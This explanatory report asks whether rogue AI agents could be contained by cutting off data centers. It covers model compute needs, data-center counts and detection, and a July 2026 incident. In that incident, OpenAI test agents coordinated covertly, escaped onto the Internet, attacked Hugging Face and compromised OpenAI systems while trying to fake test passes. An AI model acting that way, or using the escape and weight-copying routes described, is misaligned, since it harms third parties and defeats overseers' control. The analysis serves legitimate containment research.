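# Whether rogue AI agents could be contained by isolating data centers

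## What an AI agent needs to run, and the argument for cutting off data centers

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that keeps acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. One proposal for stopping such an agent is to isolate the data centers it runs on by cutting their network links or power, or by switching off their AI chips. Supporters point out that the most capable AI systems need large clusters of specialized chips, which sit in a limited number of known buildings. Critics reply that people can compress AI models until they run on ordinary computers, which are too numerous and scattered to isolate. Much of the disagreement is about physical quantities, mainly how much memory a model occupies and how fast a computer can read that memory.

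### Models, accelerators and agents

Today's AI agents run on large language models. A model is stored as a file of numbers called parameters, and the whole file is called the weights. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one, and it writes them one at a time.

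Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running the finished model (inference). Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training xAI's model Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units, but a cluster of only a few can then run it.

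Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. For inference, however, accelerators are useful mostly for their very fast memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In the first, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, and its arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, it generates the reply and has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle most of the time.

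*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as systems in which "AI tools are empowered to take action on their own". In practice, an agent combines a model with an agent program, which sends text to the model, reads the reply, carries out any command it contains (such as running code or opening a web page), and sends back the result so that the model can choose the next step. A laptop or a cheap rented server can run the agent program, which connects over the Internet to the model in a data center that may be on another continent.

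An agent program can run on a laptop while the model it uses runs in a data center. If the police seize the laptop, the model is untouched, and a copy of the agent program can start up on another machine. If an operator cuts off the data center, the agent program keeps running but gets no replies, unless it can send its requests to a model somewhere else. The argument for isolation is about models because only the model needs unusual hardware.

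### Two formulas

A model's compute footprint is the memory, processing speed, network capacity and electricity it needs in order to run. Memory comes first, because a model that does not fit in memory runs very slowly or not at all:

**Memory in bytes = (number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory**

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a common format for trained models. At 4 bits, they take up 500 gigabytes.

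The working memory is mostly the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model does not have to compute them again. Patel and Singh give its size, at 16 bits, as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes. (Layers are the model's successive processing stages, and heads are parallel units inside each layer.) The cache therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the weights take 140 gigabytes, while the cache takes 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), models that reason at length before answering are pushing texts toward 100,000 or even a million tokens. At a million tokens, a model with Llama's dimensions would need a cache of about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of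 its weights. Newer designs compress the cache, in DeepSeek's models by roughly a factor of ten compared with the original design, and an agent program can also summarize its history and start afresh. Even so, an agent that works for days on one problem needs more memory than the size of its weights suggests.

The other formula gives the highest speed at which one user, or one copy of an agent, can get tokens out of the model:

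**Ceiling in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can read from its memory. The table shows ceilings that Patel and Singh calculated for two Nvidia accelerators and a phone. The last row applies the same division to an ordinary desktop or server processor, which reads about 50 gigabytes per second according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

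| Hardware | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 70B model at 16 bits (140 GB) | 70B model at 4 bits (35 GB) | 8B model at 4 bits (4 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 8,000 | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 24 | 96 | 838 |
| Flagship phone | 77 | does not fit | does not fit | 19 |
| Ordinary processor | 50 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 12.5 |

These are upper bounds, and the 16-bit model is too big for one H100, so an operator would have to split it over several. Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip must read the cache as well as the weights. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the cache's share of the data read rises from 0.5% at 512 tokens to 24.2% at about 32,000. The upper bound drops much further if the weights do not fit in memory and the computer has to read them from disk. *LazyWeights*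 (2026) shows that the disk's speed then determines how fast the model runs.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the computer reads fewer bytes per token than the model's full size, though it must still store all the parameters. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, it occupies 93 gigabytes, but the computer reads only about 26 gigabytes per token. This design makes a large model much faster on slow memory.

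Data centers have another advantage that the single-user formula doesn't include. An operator can serve many requests at once, producing a token for each with a single pass through the weights. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, can generate at most about 145 tokens per second for one user, while the chip's arithmetic capacity would allow on the order of 10,000 across all users. Operators cannot get all of that gain because each request keeps its own cache, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) points out, and the caches fill the memory. Even so, a thousand copies of an agent in one data center can share reads of the weights, whereas copies on a thousand home computers must each read them separately.

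### Two ways to shrink a model

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 different values, so the software rounds each number to the nearest one and keeps a scale factor for every small group of parameters to limit the error. This shrinks the model to a quarter of its size and raises its speed ceiling fourfold, because there are a quarter as many bytes to read. Patel and Singh consider that worth more than a new generation of hardware. Quantization also takes little compute. They cite a method called GPTQ, which reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy and can process a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours. Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore shrink them, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published.

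Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, either its answers or its estimated probabilities for each next token. This requires a large supply of the larger model's output and money for a training run, but not its weights. Unlike quantization, which keeps the same model but stores its numbers less precisely, distillation produces a new model, usually weaker, that resembles the original in whatever the training examples covered. It is an open question how much of what made a rogue agent dangerous would carry over if its model were distilled.

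### The argument for isolation

People have argued for some years that AI is governable because its hardware is big and visible. In 2023 Avital Balwit argued, in Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, that the most dangerous models are also the easiest to regulate, because creating them takes "huge agglomerations of microchips grouped in data centers the size of football fields". In forum debates of the same period, participants applied this idea to rogue agents, arguing that if every cluster able to host a dangerous model were tracked, a model caught misbehaving would have nowhere to go. Some assumed that one copy of GPT-4 occupied about 128 H100s. Comparing that figure with Barnett's "few GPUs" gives some idea of how outdated it is.

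As an argument about containment, the reasoning needs four premises:

- Premise 1: An agent capable of serious harm needs a large cluster of accelerators.
- Premise 2: Such clusters are few, and the authorities know where they are.
- Premise 3: People can cut the clusters off in time, at a bearable cost.
- Premise 4: Nothing dangerous enough survives elsewhere.

Balwit's point supports the need for large clusters to create a model, but a rogue agent already has a trained model and only has to run it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed in a newsletter that much AI policy treats a model as a single entity in one big data center, and warned that training spread over many sites would break this approach. The approach already has problems with inference, even without such advances. Premise 1 is still supported by the size of the best models and the difficulty of pooling small machines.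 Computers that share one model must pass intermediate results to each other for every token, and home Internet connections are very slow compared with the links inside a data center. Patel and Singh expect frontier-scale models to remain a data-center workload "for the foreseeable future".

The best supported of the four claims is that large clusters are few and known. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. Epoch AI, which publishes *AI data centers*, keeps a database of just over 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. Large sites are also costly to conceal, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

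Cutting off a data center is physically easy. Brookings notes that the loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and describes attacks that damaged Amazon's cloud facilities and interrupted their power, at a time when Iran's state media was claiming a strike on the company's site in Bahrain. An operator with access can use less destructive methods. It is harder to meet premise 3's conditions that the cutoff be "in time" and "bearable". A 500-gigabyte file crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over an hour, so an agent that has reached its own weights may need only about that long to copy them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging a whole data center harms other users if important non-AI computing shares the building. The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* argues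 that once people depend on a system, each of them has some reason to resist its removal, and it becomes unclear who would decide to unplug it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that strong AI systems run across many computers, and that companies are experimenting with layers of defenses for that reason.

Critics can grant all of this. They argue that a trained model is software, which people can copy, quantize, or distill and then run on commodity hardware, the computers sold to households and ordinary businesses. This directly challenges premises 1 and 4. It also makes premise 2 largely irrelevant, because a complete list of large clusters is little help against an agent that does not need a large cluster. Critics can accept premise 3, that every large data center has an off switch, and still expect the agent to survive.

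Barnett, who wants governments to keep the power to halt AI, largely agrees with the critics. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer disk. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model after training may be prohibitively difficult and that governments should prevent the training instead. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis hope to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring regime, but make an exception if sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

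The two sides are often talking about different models. Models that fit on a household computer are much smaller than those that fill a data center, and a small model's survival refutes premise 4 only if that model is dangerous enough. The dispute therefore depends on whether a seriously harmful agent can run on a machine small enough for isolation to miss. The answer changes over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The memory needed to run a model may not fall as fast, but the trend favors the critics.

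### What "containment" could mean

How much of the argument has to be true depends on what isolation is for, and people use "containment" for at least three goals.

**Eradicating the agent** means stopping every running copy and deleting every stored one. This requires all four premises, with premise 4 in a very strict form, because weights on a disconnected disk use no accelerators and almost no electricity, and someone can start them up years later. Even a successful eradication would be hard to prove. Barnett doubts that a government could ever show other governments that every copy of a model was gone. Silence from the agent would not show that it was gone either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that a rogue AI cut off from its networks would probably not make itself known, which would tempt people to reconnect the infrastructure. The same paper says that recovery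 can begin once the agent is contained, even if it has not been eradicated, but is much easier once the agent is completely neutralized.

**Capping the agent's scale** means accepting that some copies survive while denying them the hardware to be numerous or fast. This requires much weaker premises, since it is enough that most of the world's fast memory sits in places people can cut off. By the ceilings in the table, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits runs about 160 times slower on an ordinary processor than on a B200, so the processor would need more than five months to produce what a B200 produces in a day. Gaming graphics cards fall in between. The value of a cap depends on the kind of harm. It would badly hamper an agent that has to do a great deal of research or run thousands of conversations at once, but would do little against one that needs to send only a few well-chosen messages.

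**Buying time** means slowing the agent while people do something else, such as fixing the security holes it used or tracing its copies. Isolation can help with this even if premise 4 is false, provided that it happens early. If the weights have already been copied out of the data center, a shutdown still interrupts whatever the agent was doing there, but people start searching for the copies with no list of places to look.

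## How much AI hardware sits in the largest data centers

Public data support the premise that large clusters are few and known, at least for the largest sites. The evidence is weaker for sites too small to train a frontier model but big enough to run one.

### Three ways to count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The count includes the many that run websites and company records on ordinary servers. According to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, which summarizes an analysis by the insurer Allianz Trade, the United States has 45% of the world's data centers, so there are about 12,000 worldwide.

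A narrower count includes only the large data centers of "hyperscale" companies, the few firms, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run computing on the biggest scale. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) reports 1,297 of these data centers in the third quarter of 2025, nearly three times the number in early 2018. Much of what these data centers run is ordinary cloud computing.

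The most relevant count comes from Epoch AI, which tracked 99 AI data centers in late November 2026. It defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run specialized AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally lists a site only if it will eventually have about 100 megawatts of IT power (the electricity for the computing hardware alone), though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Most sites on the list opened in 2024 or later.

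| Definition | Number worldwide | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers | about 12,000 | 2026 | Stanford HAI, Insurance Business |
| Large hyperscale sites | 1,297 | third quarter of 2025 | Synergy Research Group |
| Large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks | 99 | November 2026 | Epoch AI |

Of these counts, the hyperscale count with planned sites included is closest to "a few thousand facilities," though none matches exactly. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) lists almost 1,500 future large data centers, which would bring the total to about 2,800. A few thousand is too high an estimate for facilities with tens of thousands of leading accelerators, but probably too low for those with at least one server full of them.

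The definition of a "site" also varies. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that buildings less than 10 kilometers apart can count as one data center, even if no network connects them. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that treats Google's campuses in Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, as one cluster, while Epoch AI lists them separately.

### Shares by site, owner and country

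Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a site's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The unit suits training better than inference, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit. By this measure, the largest site in late November was Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division and had about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had 818,000. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had about 770,000 each. Together the five sites had about 4.9 million.

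Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on December 3 the tracked sites held 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A copy of the site data that Globaia (2026) published in early September adds up to 13.9 million H100-equivalents on 13.3 gigawatts of IT power. At the same ratio, the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch AI reported in late November would support about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, and the world total would be about 36 million. The five largest sites would then hold 13% or 14% of the world's AI computing capacity, or between 9% and 23% across the confidence interval.

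By a rough estimate from the same figures, about 120 sites hold half of the world's AI computing. The 99 tracked sites fall about 1.4 million H100-equivalents short of half. If the next largest sites hold between 50,000 and 100,000 each, another 15 to 30 would make up the difference. The total would be about 25 sites if Epoch AI's true coverage is at the top of its range, and between 200 and 300 if it is at the bottom.

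The number of sites that hold nine tenths of the total is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how big the untracked sites are. Reaching nine tenths takes a further 16 million H100-equivalents from those sites. That means roughly 400 to 900 sites in all if the untracked ones average 20,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents each, or about 1,700 if they average 10,000. Both estimates assume that Epoch AI has missed few of the biggest sites, which is more likely to be true in the United States than in China.

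If governments managed to cut off all of those sites, the remaining tenth would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025. Isolation on that scale would severely hamper anyone training a frontier model, but an agent that needs only a few accelerators would still have many places to run.

AI hardware is not clearly becoming more concentrated, because the largest site's computing capacity is growing about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, which is also a doubling every seven months.

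AI hardware is far more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This makes isolation more practical, since these five companies could in principle cut off most of the world's AI hardware without anyone visiting a hundred sites. However, none of the five owns Colossus 2, the largest site.

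Companies also often use data centers they do not own. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of that site, alongside SpaceX's own AI division. Rental arrangements at many other sites are secret, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a data center or how much of it they use. Watching the leading labs would not be enough either, because a lot of AI computing capacity is outside their control, according to Epoch AI.

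Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the figures are right, two governments have legal authority over roughly four fifths of that capacity. Hyperscale computing as a whole also clusters by region. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports that 20 states or metropolitan areas hold 60% of hyperscale capacity, and that Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing alone hold 17%.

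The Chinese figures are less reliable than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Epoch AI data it uses for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large or very large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023. Outsiders do not know how many accelerators most of them hold today.

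### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the Chinese sites outsiders have studied closely. In early November 2026, Epoch AI put its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The table shows where that figure comes from and how quickly it went out of date. The Horinger numbers are from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| | Horinger, November 2026 | Colossus 2, August 2026 | Colossus 2, late November 2026 |
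|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 |
| IT power (megawatts) | 170 | 946 | 1,246 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 | about 1,180 |
| Horinger's capacity as a share of Colossus 2's | – | 7.3% | 5.5% |

Horinger uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2 did in August but has 7% of the computing capacity, because its Ascend 910B and 910C chips do less than half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's. The cause is partly Huawei's designs and partly a shortage of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte. Inefficient chips make hidden Chinese clusters easier to find, because they have to draw more electricity and shed more heat than American clusters of the same capacity.

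The gap is a good measure of the race between the two countries but a poor guide to containment. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents amount to about 10,000 servers with eight H100s each, so an agent that needs one such server could run thousands of copies there. A site can therefore matter even if it ranks far below the largest. American officials also have no authority to order Horinger switched off.

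TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference rather than training. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger's next building imply that each of these chips is equivalent to about half an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would have roughly Horinger's current capacity. DeepSeek's schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

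### Why large sites are hard to hide

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which has to leave the building. A 100-megawatt site therefore needs rows of large fans or cooling towers, usually around the buildings or on the roofs. It also needs a substation to bring in power, and usually a line of diesel generators in case the grid fails. Warehouses and factories may have one of these features, but Epoch AI says the combination distinguishes a modern AI data center from similar buildings.

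Analysts can estimate the size of a data center from its cooling equipment. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

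Satellite images can also show whether a building is running. At Horinger, analysts concluded that Building 5 had opened by August 2026 because its construction looked complete and the image showed smears of color where fans were turning. According to the Epoch AI notes in Globaia's copy, snow lay in the fan openings of only some cooling units at an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei. This suggested that those units were off, since warm air would have melted the snow.

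Large data centers can be detected long before they open. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins. In the United States, builders also have to file for permits, and an air-quality permit usually lists the number and size of the diesel generators. Photographs can reveal equipment that the permits omit. At Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two Memphis sites, Cleanview found that the original permits covered 15 gas turbines, while aerial photographs at the peak showed 35.

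This data comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that uses mostly public sources. Its database launched in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, the database covered an estimated 46%. Governments with their own satellites, power-grid records and legal powers could presumably find more, at least on their own territory.

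The outside of a data center doesn't always show how much AI hardware it holds. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators. In Atlanta, xAI put about 12,400 Nvidia accelerators in a building shared with other tenants, so it is hard to estimate xAI's share from the cooling equipment outside. The cluster became public because Business Insider reported on documents sent to a county development agency. A satellite image shows at most that a building is running, not which model is running in it.

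Smaller installations are also much harder to spot. The tracked sites use roughly one kilowatt of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a server with eight H100s gives off about as much heat as a few electric ovens, which is too little to detect from orbit.

### What the counts miss

Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. They include most university clusters and many data centers run by smaller cloud firms. These firms are a particular problem for containment because they rent accelerators to strangers over the Internet, and a rogue agent with money would look much like any other customer.

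Company server rooms are another gap in containment. Oladimeji (2026), in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity*, cites Synergy's estimate that companies' own facilities hold 32% of all data center capacity, down from 56% in 2018. Their share of AI computing is surely lower, since five large firms own 71% of it. But Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* says that demand for generative AI and GPUs is boosting these facilities after years of almost no growth. Containment depends on the amount of hardware in them, which is rising even though their share of capacity is shrinking.

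Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because their buyers and sellers try to hide them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

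The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations as diverted from the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other estimates sales in China by multiplying the number of dealers by how much each one sells. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close. But the interval is wide because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

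The individual cases vary widely in scale. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In one of the smallest, a college student handled six chips. Reporters found dozens of dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal, and one described companies ordering 200 or 300 at a time. 300 H100s could fit in an ordinary server room and run many copies of a large model.

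Some of the smuggled chips are probably in large data centers that satellites can see, so the counts don't miss all of them. Still, the smuggling suggests that a complete list would be hard to keep. Smugglers apparently moved hundreds of thousands of accelerators even though the United States had export controls, criminal penalties and the manufacturer's cooperation.

### Data centers as targets

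The best-known strategy that relies on the visibility of large sites concerns rivalry between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI far beyond human ability, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the superpowers are already in it.

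The paper describes a series of increasingly drastic actions a state could take. The state would begin by spying on the developer's staff and offices. It could then move to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, and after that to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centers would be a more drastic step, though the paper describes them as unlikely to be necessary. The most drastic actions are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

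Concentrating AI hardware in a large data center makes it easier to find and attack. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a hypothetical American superintelligence project in the desert as "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". A government might bury its data center in response, but the paper argues that this would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Fitting in a larger cluster later would be very hard. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the construction, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get at the finished site.

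Dispersal is a harder problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*. Jack Clark's warning about training spread over many sites applies here, and *Data Center Richness* describes training across several campuses as a growing focus for the industry. About 120 sites hold half of the world's AI computing, so a determined state could spread its project widely. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial reply, since the lower rungs of its escalation ladder target people and software, and spies can follow a project's staff, messages and code wherever the chips are. This is a reasonable answer for a government program, but it helps much less against a rogue agent, which has no employees or offices to spy on.

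A state planning an attack must also know what to target. Colossus 2 has three users, and a large site may serve millions of ordinary customers while one part of it trains an alarming AI system. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states demand inspections of each other's data centers, under threat of sabotage, so that they can spare those that only run consumer services. They also want large data centers to be far from cities, and they suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a project without revealing its secrets, though they call this idea speculative. Until such inspections exist, a state can determine the size of a rival's data center much more easily than its purpose.

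For smaller actors, the paper proposes a different policy, nonproliferation, under which governments would track high-end chips, stop smuggling and protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. The smuggling estimates suggest that governments are still far from tracking chips reliably. The paper presents sabotage as a way to stop a project before it produces a dangerous system, not as a remedy for an agent that has already escaped. According to the paper, "there may be no wrestling back control" if one powerful AI gets loose.

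## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the Internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was about as well placed to isolate the agents as anyone could realistically be, because it had made the models, ran them on computers it controlled, and could stop them without asking a government or another company. But the attack was over before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

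### The course of the incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that also took part. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities.

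OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, study how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly looking for information about how the scoring worked so they could fake a pass.

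| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden Internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it does not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
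| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the Internet and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert goes off at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
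| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

According to Hugging Face's dates, the attack began on July 9, two days before the first break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI records (Fortune, 2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

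### Where the models ran, and whether any weights left

The models attacked Hugging Face while running in OpenAI's research environment. They sent commands over the Internet, partly through a customer's test environment at the cloud provider Modal. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a small program that checked every five seconds for new instructions, which had to come from the models. Stopping the models would therefore have stopped the attack, while locking them out of any other system closed only one route.

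OpenAI has not named the data centers involved, and it ran part of its research environment on a public cloud service. It could stop the jobs whether or not it owned the buildings.

The published reports do not establish whether any model weights left OpenAI. The company's report lists what the agents took from Hugging Face and describes no attempt to copy a model, but OpenAI has not said that it checked for this and ruled it out. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that computer systems use to access one another. OpenAI has not said whether any of those secrets could give access to the model weights. The best reason to doubt that the agents took the weights is that they were trying to pass ExploitGym, and a copy of the model would not have helped them do that.

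The outside investigators could not answer the question. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behavior up to July 13, which excluded the extent of the security breach, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. They spent six days on site, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that OpenAI supplied. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or question the research model. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

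There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation".

### What stopped the agents

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, the first big drop in their numbers. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack,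 so any such shutdown was presumably not a response to it.

On July 13, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems and had Modal lock them out of the test environment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. The lockout protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents. Some treated the loss of access as a temporary fault and waited for it to pass. Over the next six days, agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks.

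OpenAI used its off switch on July 19, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened during that time, when agents read the 956 secrets, took full control of a server that ran one of the company's internal systems and created an administrator account. By the next day OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs. It also cut off all outbound network access for the affected kind of research job, then restored it selectively. OpenAI did this without shutting down a data center, and it reports no effect on its products.

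OpenAI took longer to secure the model's weights. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family and had locked down its weights. OpenAI says it stopped all training and inference for the model and models derived from it on July 25. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day it shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It has not announced that it deleted the checkpoints.

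OpenAI needed ten days after the alert to find the last known running version, even though it was searching its own computers and had complete authority over them. Eradicating a model from other people's computers would require a much harder search. OpenAI also did not have to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying customers were using. Shutting down an unreleased prototype is easier, so it is weak evidence that a company would turn off a model its customers pay for.

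### The delay before the shutdown

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the Internet. The first shutdown came nearly eight weeks later, on July 19. Almost all of that delay was in recognizing that there was something to stop, since the hours between the final alert and the shutdown made up less than half a percent of it.

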